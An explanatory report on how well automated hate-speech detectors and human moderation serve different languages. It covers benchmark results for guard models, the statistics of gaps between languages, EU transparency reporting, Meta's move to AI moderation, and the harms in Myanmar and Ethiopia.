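| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Italian | 32.5 / 75.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 49.0 / 24.3 | 26.1 / 11.4 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
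| Dutch | 30.8 / 67.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 45.7 / 25.7 | 25.1 / 10.0 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
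| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

No system kept both its rate of flagging harmless cases and its rate of missing hateful ones below 20% in any language. When the word list and the classifier made fewer errors of one kind, they mostly made more of the other. The word list flagged more harmless cases in English, where it matches the most words, than in any other language, and it missed all the implicit hate in Arabic and Hindi. The classifier's typical score for a harmless case ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 would flag the typical harmless case in Portuguese but not in French.

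#### Native speakers as the standard

Because error rates depend on the threshold, Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranks the cases. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

They compared each system with the native speakers who had reviewed the cases. A person gives a yes-or-no label instead of a score, but AUC still works if ties count as half. Let s be the share of hateful cases a person labels hateful and t the share of harmless cases the person labels harmless. Then:

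AUC = s × t + ½ × [s × (1 − t) + (1 − s) × t] = (s + t) / 2

This average of s and t is called balanced accuracy, and it puts people and systems on the same scale.

| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
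| Italian | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably below the native speakers. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and all three guard models in French, where the human standard was unusually low because annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful. Sabadin and colleagues take this to mean that the French cases are contested. Röttger and colleagues, who built the suite, attributed most disagreements across its languages to annotators not following the guidelines. Under either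 explanation, the French results do not show that the guard models were unusually skilled.

### Arabic and romanised Hindi

The larger Qwen3Guard ranked cases better than the small one in nine languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Its ranking was barely better in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi. At the setting tested, it missed between 9% and 24% of implicit hate in those nine languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi, both higher than the smaller model's miss rates.

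A shortage of Arabic training data does not explain this. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, compared with about 3% each for German and French, yet the 8B model missed only 16% of implicit hate in German and 12% in French. The variety of Arabic may matter more. The test cases are in Egyptian Arabic, whereas machine translation tends to produce the formal standard language. For Hindi, machine translation normally uses Devanagari, while the test cases are in the Latin letters that many people use online. Running the same cases in standard Arabic and in Devanagari would show how much of the gap comes from dialect and script.

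Script is probably only part of the problem in Hindi. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a newer guard model, missed 22.2% of harmful chatbot replies in machine-translated Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. Another model, *IndicGuard* (2026), trained for ten Indian languages as well as English, had a gap of only about 0.01 in F1 in its developers' evaluation. Targeted training may therefore close much of the gap, but neither evaluation used social media posts.

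In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless cases, more than in any other language. It also missed 16% of implicit hate in Arabic. It missed 40% in romanised Hindi and at most 6% in every other language. On a platform that used PolyGuard to remove posts, an Arabic speaker could have a post condemning hatred taken down and still see more veiled attacks than a Spanish speaker would.

### Why false positives alone are misleading

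Romanised Hindi looks like the best-treated language under four of the five systems if the only measure is how often they wrongly flag harmless posts. The word list flagged none of the harmless Hindi cases, but only because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and don't match anything written in Latin letters. It also missed all the implicit hate.

The 8B Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi cases, its lowest rate in any language. However, it flagged only 23% of the implicit hate, so it barely distinguished hateful messages from harmless ones. In English, it flagged 26% of the harmless cases and 91% of the implicit hate. Its low false-positive rate in Hindi reflects how rarely it flags Hindi messages at all.

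Miss rates alone can mislead in the same way. The toxicity classifier missed 19% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, the lowest rate of the five systems, but it flagged 58% of the harmless cases. A fair comparison across languages requires the miss rate, the false-positive rate and a ranking measure such as AUC, which shows whether a different threshold could help.

### How large a gap would arise by chance?

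A comparison of many languages will always have a worst one, even if a detector serves them all equally well. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and each test has 100 cases. The standard error of one measured rate is:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

With ten independent measurements, the highest and lowest differ by about 3.1 standard errors on average, or roughly 9 points. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this 20,000 times and got an average gap of 9.2 points. In their other results, all for a true error rate of 10%, the gap grows with the number of languages and shrinks slowly as tests get larger.

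| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, fails for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. It resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the gap each time. Because the gap cannot be negative, the resulting interval almost never includes zero. In the simulations, the interval never included zero, even when all the languages had the same true rate. When the true gap was 10 points, the 95% intervals contained it only 64–76% of the time.

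Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. It pools the outcomes from all languages, shuffles them, reassigns them so that each language keeps its original number of cases, and records the new gap. The average gap over thousands of rounds is the gap to expect under equal treatment, and the p-value is the share of rounds with a gap at least as large as the observed one. The test shuffles whole templates because cases made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

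| System | Error | Observed gap | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Implicit hate missed | 68.6 | 23.5 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless cases flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| PolyGuard | Implicit hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 | below 0.001 |
| PolyGuard | Harmless cases flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 | 0.50 |

The gaps in protection between languages are larger than chance would explain, even when romanised Hindi is left out. The differences in over-flagging could easily be due to chance, which weakens the claim that PolyGuard concentrates both failures on Arabic speakers. Its extra misses in Arabic are well supported, but Arabic may not have the most over-flagging in a new set of cases.

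To have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate of 20% when the others are at 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmful cases, harmless cases and each type of abuse being compared. Multilingual HateCheck has only about 140 implicit cases per language, and AfriHate sets aside only about 100 hateful tweets for testing in Yorùbá, so both have too few. Multilingual HateCheck's implicit cases also come from only about 20 templates per language. This made the gap expected by chance 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases, so the 140 cases are equivalent to only about 50 independent ones (140 / 1.7²). The test could detect a failure as large as the one in Arabic, but the difference between 9% missed in English and 19% in Polish is weak evidence of a real gap.

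### How far the results reach

None of the eleven languages is truly low-resource, so the experiment did not directly test languages such as Tigrinya or Quechua. Sabadin and colleagues think it probably understates the disparities. The test cases are also invented, short and mostly templated. They are not translations of one another, so the cases in one language may be harder than those in another. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi, which eases this concern because it shows that people who know the languages can tell the cases apart.

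The guard models were tested outside their intended task. Their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, and a harmless message that quotes a hateful one may look like an unsafe request. This could explain why they flag so many harmless cases in every language, but not why they miss so many more hateful cases in two of the languages. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have trained on its cases, which would inflate their scores.

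The study's three authors are all connected to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and one is its founder and chief executive. The company's work includes the approach they favour, which judges a message by what it does instead of how it is worded. They tested five existing systems, none of which was a Tuteliq product or designed that way, so the experiment shows that those five fall short but not that the alternative would do better. They released their code and every system's output, so others can check the figures.

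Written test cases also cannot show how much abuse a detector would catch on a real platform, where harmless posts vastly outnumber hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that full automation there would either miss much hate speech or flag a lot of harmless content.

### Southeast Asian languages

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides functional tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used national laws to help choose the target groups, which include people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. Language models translated 655 English templates, and native translators corrected or replaced the translations. Three native speakers then reviewed each of 16,415 cases. The researchers kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and raised no objection to the wording.

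They tested twelve models on these cases and on an earlier suite for Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the English-based everyday speech of Singapore. The table shows F1 scores for four of the models. It also gives results for Gemma, an open model from Google, after further training on about 44,000 labelled posts in the eight languages.

| Language | o3 | Gemini | Gemma | Gemma, further trained | Pangea |
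|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Tamil | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Malay | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Mandarin | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Singlish | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Tagalog | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

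Before further training, OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, did best in every language. Its scores varied by 9 points across languages, compared with 20 for Pangea, a weaker open model whose initial training left out Tagalog. In Arabic and Hindi, by contrast, better guard models had wider gaps. The two experiments used different languages and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that greater capability need not widen the gap. The results may differ because o3 is a general-purpose model answering a direct question about hate speech, whereas the guard models rely on narrower safety training that uses largely translated data.

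Further training had mixed effects. It raised Gemma above o3 in Vietnamese, Thai and Singlish, and it raised another open model, Sealion, from 0.58 to 0.74 in Tagalog. These gains are encouraging because the training posts came from social media and the test cases did not, so the models weren't just learning patterns specific to one dataset. But Gemma lost 12 points in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues attribute some losses in other languages to an imbalance between hateful and non-hateful training posts, but this cannot explain the loss in Mandarin, where the training set was evenly split. They suggest that the Mandarin set contained too few of the disguised spellings found in the test, such as words written in Latin letters.

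Before further training, the models did worst on counter-speech and also struggled with denials of hate. The model that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2022 had the same weaknesses. F1 scores alone do not show whether Tagalog speakers would suffer more from missed abuse or from wrongful flags. The suite has no cases that deliberately mix languages, although people in the region often do so, sometimes to evade moderation.

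### General-purpose models as moderators

A small model trained to detect abuse can outperform a general-purpose model that is only asked to apply a platform's rules. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 36 English hate-speech datasets. It averaged 70.3 on 17 tasks from those datasets, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5 mini. Part of the advantage may come from learning how each dataset's annotators applied their labels.

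Most evidence on newer models in low-resource languages concerns what people ask chatbots. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1 across categories of harm, at only 54%.

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested whether five models judged Urdu social media posts the same way in the original and in English translation. Each model classified a post as hateful, offensive or normal, translated it, and then classified the translation. The label changed for 16–18% of posts with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for 27–32% with two small open models. Between 2.4% (GPT-4o) and 9.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of all posts were labelled normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English.

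Those last figures are shares of all posts, including harmless ones, so they are not miss rates. A poor translation can also change a label as easily as a poor reading of Urdu. When the researchers repeated the test on 125 posts, a weaker translation system changed the labels of 19–25% of them, compared with 12–15% for Google Translate. The measure also leaves out any hateful post that a model labels normal in both languages. There may be many, because human annotators had labelled as hateful 1,216 posts that all five models labelled normal in their original form. Kara-Isitt and colleagues did not review those posts to see whether the models or the annotators were wrong.

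## Do platforms give each language the same staff and tools, and can outsiders tell?

Platforms employ far more moderators for some languages than for others, even relative to how much people post in them. Outsiders can see this because European law makes the largest platforms publish staff numbers by language. They can tell much less about how well the automated tools work in each language, and the law requires no figures for languages such as Hausa, Hindi or Tigrinya.

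### Moderators relative to posts

The broadest comparison is *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), which covers YouTube, Meta (Facebook and Instagram together), TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn. The researchers averaged each platform's moderator counts from its reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. If a platform listed nobody for an official EU language, they recorded zero.

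YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all the EU's official languages, while X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had none for several, mostly in southern, eastern and northern Europe. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that about 16 million X users in the EU (14%) had no moderator for their national language, along with 8 million LinkedIn users (16%) and 7 million Snapchat users (7%). These are counts of people by country, and many of them also post in other languages. In the affected countries, an average of 31% of tweets were in languages for which X had no moderators.

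More people post in English than in Bulgarian, so equal numbers of moderators would not mean equal attention. For X and YouTube, the researchers therefore estimated how much people post in each language, using 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the languages, and the researchers adjusted its output to match the judgements of native speakers. They then compared each language with English:

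relative allocation = (moderators in the language / posts in the language) / (English moderators / English posts)

On X, Portuguese had 9% as many moderators per post as English, and Arabic and Spanish each had 7%. X had about 27 moderators for every million English posts a day, but only about two for every million in Arabic or Spanish. According to *Language Disparities*, languages spoken mainly in the Global South received an average of 55% of the English allocation on YouTube, compared with 7.5% on X. YouTube gave most other European languages proportionally more moderators than English. Allocations as low as X's are therefore not inevitable for a large platform.

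The ratio of moderators to posts is unreliable for small languages. On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators, although there were 78 times as many Italian posts. The study found that only Bulgarian and German had more moderators per post than English. But The Media Leader reports one Bulgarian moderator for 92,000 tweets a day, or about 11 per million, which is below the English rate. At least one of these figures must be wrong or measured differently. One person also cannot cover nights and holidays, however few people post in the language.

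English is also only a point of comparison, and its own staffing may be too low. Post counts don't measure how much abuse a language has, and a language with little abuse needs fewer moderators. The researchers suggest several possible explanations for the gaps but could not test them. These include uneven pressure from regulators, higher advertising revenue in wealthy markets, and a policy at some companies of hiring one moderator per language. A separate simulation by Tonneau and colleagues suggests that the shortage matters, because Twitter's reported staff would have prevented almost no exposure to hate in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

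### Staff counts in 2025 and 2026

The table shows newer counts for large and small languages. The X figures come from X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2025, which lists each moderator's main language and any additional ones. The Meta figures come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). They cover January to June 2025 and include Instagram. A zero means the company listed nobody for that language.

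| Language | X, main language | X, additional language | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,117 | 0 | 310 |
| German | 69 | 71 | 635 |
| French | 67 | 74 | 606 |
| Spanish | 15 | 41 | 3,045 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 22 | 2,154 |
| Italian | 1 | 2 | 343 |
| Polish | 0 | 1 | 135 |
| Dutch | 0 | 0 | 111 |
| Romanian | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Bulgarian | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Latvian | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Estonian | 0 | 0 | 3 |
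| Maltese | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Irish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X listed no moderators who speak 12 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Swedish, Czech and Romanian, even as an additional language. English was the main language of 88% of its 1,275 moderators, who cover posts worldwide. The seven main languages in the report add up to the full 1,275, so any moderators who work mainly in Arabic or Japanese must be counted under another language. According to Daily Dot, X had earlier reported 2,294 moderators, including 81 for German, 20 for Spanish and 2 for Italian. X has since cut the total by 44%, and most of the cut must have fallen on English because X had so few Italian and Spanish moderators to begin with.

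Meta's staffing is broader but also uneven. For every million monthly Facebook users in the countries where a language is official, Meta has about 24 reviewers for Croatian, 21 for Slovak, 17 for German (Germany and Austria), 9 for Italian, 6 for Polish and 3 for Latvian. The figures are rough because the reviewers also handle Instagram, but they show that a language's size doesn't determine how well Meta staffs it. The Spanish and Portuguese teams also cover posts from outside Europe, so their large headcounts are not comparable with the German team's. About 4,600 other reviewers worldwide handle material, such as nudity, that doesn't require knowledge of a particular language.

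A change in the counting rules makes these moderator counts hard to compare over time. Starting with reports on the second half of 2025, a platform must count a moderator under every language the person speaks well. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports under the new rules from eight platforms. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. Its English count therefore rose from 310 to its entire reported workforce without Meta hiring anyone for English. Any new comparison that uses English as the baseline would therefore make other languages look worse off. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators as working in no particular language, without further explanation.

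TikTok has reduced its EU moderation staff while automating more. It had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024) and 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). By then, Social Media Today reports, automated systems made 94.1% of its removals without human review. In 2024 TikTok had no moderators for Irish or Maltese. It said it covered at least one official language of every member state, which can still be true because English is an official language in Ireland and Malta.

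### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their moderation twice a year. They must disclose how many posts they restricted, how many users complained and how many decisions they reversed. They must also report how many moderators they have and how accurate their automated tools are for each official EU language. Until recently each company chose its own format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the first reports in the new format for February 2026 and a second round for August.

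The templates require more detail than the law's phrase "indicators of accuracy" suggests. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall separately, with rows for each language and for each type of moderation system. They may count a moderator under a language only if the person has at least B2 (upper-intermediate) proficiency in it. They must also estimate how much prohibited material users see, for instance as a share of all views, but the estimate goes in a free-text field with no breakdown by language.

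The main limit of the language requirements is that they cover only the EU's 24 official languages. A company can comply fully without disclosing anything about its tools or staff for Arabic, Bengali or Amharic, even for users in Europe. Researchers cannot get this information from the Commission's public database of individual moderation decisions either. Platforms may choose whether to state a post's language there, and the research group AlgoSoc found that none of the eight very large platforms it studied did so.

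### Do the reports give accuracy by language?

Only some platforms report accuracy by language. Of the eight that Trujillo and colleagues examined, Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy, precision and recall for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for 7, though the paper elsewhere says LinkedIn reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures, since a post in Russian from Latvia would count towards the Latvian figure.

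The table shows the overall values for the second half of 2025, as the companies reported them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube (user posts) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

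Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 even though its tools missed 48% of what they should have caught. If YouTube's three figures describe the same sample, about 1.1% of the items in it broke the rules and the tools missed nearly all of them (a recall of 0.0015), despite an accuracy of 99%. That recall may reflect how Google calculated the measure more than how YouTube moderates.

X's recall of 0.99 isn't necessarily evidence of better protection. To calculate recall, a company has to know how many prohibited posts its tools missed, and it can only find out reliably by having people check a random sample of everything users post. The templates ask for recall "for automatically removed content", which leaves the sample unclear. Suppose a language has 1,000 abusive posts, the tools remove 300, and moderators and user reports turn up another 20. If the company counts only the posts it knows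 about, it reports a recall of 300/320, or 94%, when the true figure is 30%. With no moderators for that language, the company might find none of the missed posts and report 100%. Platforms must describe their method in a free-text field, but unless they all use comparable samples, a high recall may only mean that few people looked for missed posts.

The overall values are also a poor measure of how well tools detect hate speech, because they cover every kind of violation. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU. Spam accounted for 46% of them and hateful conduct for 4%. Automation handled 99% of the spam removals, 49% of those for hateful conduct and 11% of those for violence and incitement. Tools that were excellent at finding Polish spam could therefore have a high combined score even if they missed much of the hate speech in Polish.

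Before the templates, Meta published a different measure by language, the share of automated removals that it later reversed. On Facebook this ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. Its overall figure was 4.1%, lower than in any single language, probably because it also covered Instagram and items with no language. A high rate suggests that the tools remove too much, but a low rate is harder to interpret. The Irish rate was 6.3%, but Meta listed no Irish reviewers. The tools may have made few mistakes, Irish speakers may seldom have appealed, or the people handling their appeals may not have recognised the errors.

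The companies' totals are also hard to check. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user posts under its rules, but submitted only 170,000 matching records to the Commission's database. X reported about 21 million such actions and submitted no matching records. Trujillo and colleagues advise researchers to cross-check these figures before using them for comparisons.

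### Why high precision can hide missed abuse

Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the law mostly requires the wrong measures. Counts of removals and appeals describe what a platform did, but checking whether it acted correctly requires judging a sample of posts and calculating precision, recall or prevalence. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, so Meta had probably removed more harmless posts. Outsiders could not tell how many more, because not everyone appeals and some groups appeal more readily than others.

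Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team of the design company Canva, traces the problem to the drafting of the law. When the Commission consulted companies in 2020, it asked which measures they already published voluntarily, and the final requirements closely resemble that list. Davy calls the accuracy indicators published so far "essentially meaningless" and writes that the templates did not change the definitions of the measures. This last criticism is partly unfair, because the templates name precision and recall and require platforms to report them by language. But these requirements apply only to automated tools and don't specify how to draw the sample. The reports for late 2025 support much of Davy's criticism.

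Meta has since started to publish precision for its enforcement as a whole. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced the measure as a way to track mistaken removals. In the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Each is a single worldwide figure. Even precision figures for every language would not show how much abuse stayed up, as an example with two invented languages illustrates.

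| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive posts removed | 800 | 100 |
| Harmless posts removed | 80 | 10 |
| Precision | 91% | 91% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 90% |

The 900 abusive posts still up in language B don't affect its precision. A company can raise its precision by removing only the most blatant abuse and leaving the rest. Meta attributed its progress in reducing mistakes in 2025 partly to "more targeted deployment of automated systems", which could have involved this trade-off. A worldwide recall figure would help, but not enough, because the languages with the most posts would dominate it.

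### Meta's move from reviewers to language models

In March 2026, Meta said its newer AI systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It also said they recognize regional code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji. If this is true, the new systems should catch some of the coded abuse that older detectors miss.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises *Financial Times* reporting that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources expected this to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason for the change. It said that in tests since March the models had made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers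 and found 10% more violations.

Some employees disagreed. One told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that such a fast rollout had too little oversight. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that critics inside the company considered its performance measures insufficient. Meta rejected that criticism. These accounts are anonymous, and the test results come from Meta itself, so neither side has offered evidence that outsiders can check.

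The reported improvement is an average, so moderation could still have worsened in smaller languages. Suppose 95% of the test decisions concern large languages, where the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%, and 5% concern small ones, where it rises from 10% to 12.5%. The overall error rate falls to 8.7%, which is 13% fewer errors, although speakers of the small languages face 25% more. According to The Decoder, Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers. A language with one reviewer, or none, has supplied few such decisions, so the new system may perform worse in languages that already lacked reviewers.

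Meta's March announcement gives no results by language and no figure for hate speech. Meta reports that the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It says they also found more than twice as many cases of adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%. The European templates require results for 24 languages, but those results cover the language models and Meta's other automated tools together. Meta already had reviewers for 23 of the 24, so nearly all the languages it has added fall outside the reporting rules.

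"Covers" could mean anything from accepting text in a language to judging it as well as a native speaker would. Qwen3Guard's training data included Arabic, for example, but its larger version missed most of the implicit hate in that language. The 98% figure is also a share of people, many of whom speak more than one language, so someone who speaks Tigrinya and Amharic might count as covered if the system handles only Amharic. With more than five billion people online, the remaining 2% would be over 100 million people.

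Meta's own estimates of how much abuse its users see may also become harder to interpret. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it will use AI to help measure the prevalence of prohibited content. If the model that checks the sample misses the same Tigrinya insults as the moderation model, those insults will stay on the platform and be missing from the estimate. Native speakers would have to label part of the sample in each language to reveal the error.

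## What has happened to speakers where moderation was weak?

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, Facebook left up posts that encouraged violence against ethnic minorities during periods of mass killing. In Israel and the Palestinian territories, it wrongly removed Arabic posts and missed abuse in Hebrew. Users of several less-resourced languages report that platforms leave hateful posts up and wrongly remove others.

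To blame such harm on weak detection, one has to show that the detector missed the posts, that the platform would have removed them if it had found them, and that removing them would have prevented the harm. Researchers have much better evidence that posts stayed up than that removal would have prevented violence. A post may also stay up because the platform has nobody who can read it or because its rules allow it. The recommendation algorithm, which chooses what users see, may then spread the post widely.

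### Myanmar

In 2018, a year after mass atrocities against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, the company commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to study Facebook's role there. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) drew on documents, interviews with Facebook employees and consultations with about 60 other people, including activists and government representatives. Facebook paid for the study, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not audit the company or judge how well it carried out its policies.

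BSR found that people were using Facebook to spread hatred, incite violence and coordinate harm, and that activists, women and minorities were censoring themselves as a result. Interviews are good evidence of self-censorship, because people know what they have stopped posting, but weaker evidence of what caused an attack. BSR wrote that posts had been linked to violence, but that the relationship was "not fully understood".

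The people BSR consulted mostly considered Facebook's rules adequate and its enforcement poor. Facebook had no office in Myanmar and just over 60 Burmese or Myanmar-focused staff for about 20 million users, though it planned to have 100 by the end of 2018. Some interviewees doubted that software could learn Burmese from the little data available. The lack of data could plausibly explain weak detection, but BSR did not measure how much abuse the detectors missed. Facebook told BSR that it used AI mainly to find posts for people to review, so better detection would have achieved little without more Burmese speakers to review those posts.

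Some of the failures had little to do with detection. Local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, and in August 2018 the company banned 20 military individuals and organisations, which it could identify without a hate-speech detector. The recommendation algorithm may also have played a part. According to *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the rights group Global Witness said the algorithm was still amplifying army propaganda after the military coup of February 2021.

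Writing for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted BSR's main criticism and agreed that the company should do more to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Facebook (2018) also reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year, but that figure does not show what share of violating content it missed. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, the company never disclosed how many moderators it eventually hired. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's report "anodyne" and disputed news accounts that treated it as an admission of guilt.

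There is good evidence that Facebook enforced its rules poorly in Myanmar and that people used it to incite violence. No one knows how many attacks better detection would have prevented.

### Northern Ethiopia

The war between Ethiopia's federal government and the regional government of Tigray, which began in November 2020, may have killed as many as 600,000 civilians. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) concludes that Meta, Facebook's owner, contributed to abuses against Tigrayans. Amnesty analysed leaked company documents and interviewed six affected people and nine experts, including journalists and content moderators. Amnesty is not neutral, since two of the six, one of them an Amnesty employee, were suing Meta in Kenya, and Amnesty had joined the case as an interested party.

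Facebook posts gave the name, photo and workplace of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry, and accused him of links to the party that governed Tigray. According to Amnesty International (2023), they also included his home address. His son repeatedly reported the posts to Meta. On 3 November 2021, a few weeks after the posts appeared, a group of men killed the professor outside his home.

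The son had reported the posts, so Meta did not need a detector to find them. Either nobody reviewed the reports in time, or a reviewer decided that the posts broke no rule. A good detector might have flagged them earlier, but a post that gives a name, an address and a political accusation may not contain any words typical of abuse. The timing and the personal details make it plausible that the posts contributed to the killing, as Amnesty concludes. Proving it would require evidence that the killers used the posts and would not have found the victim otherwise.

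The evidence of weak detection is more direct for Ethiopia as a whole. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that Facebook had no hate speech classifiers for Ethiopia, although it considered the country to be at the highest risk. The article draws on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. According to one document, building a classifier typically took a year once a country became a priority, which is very slow in a war.

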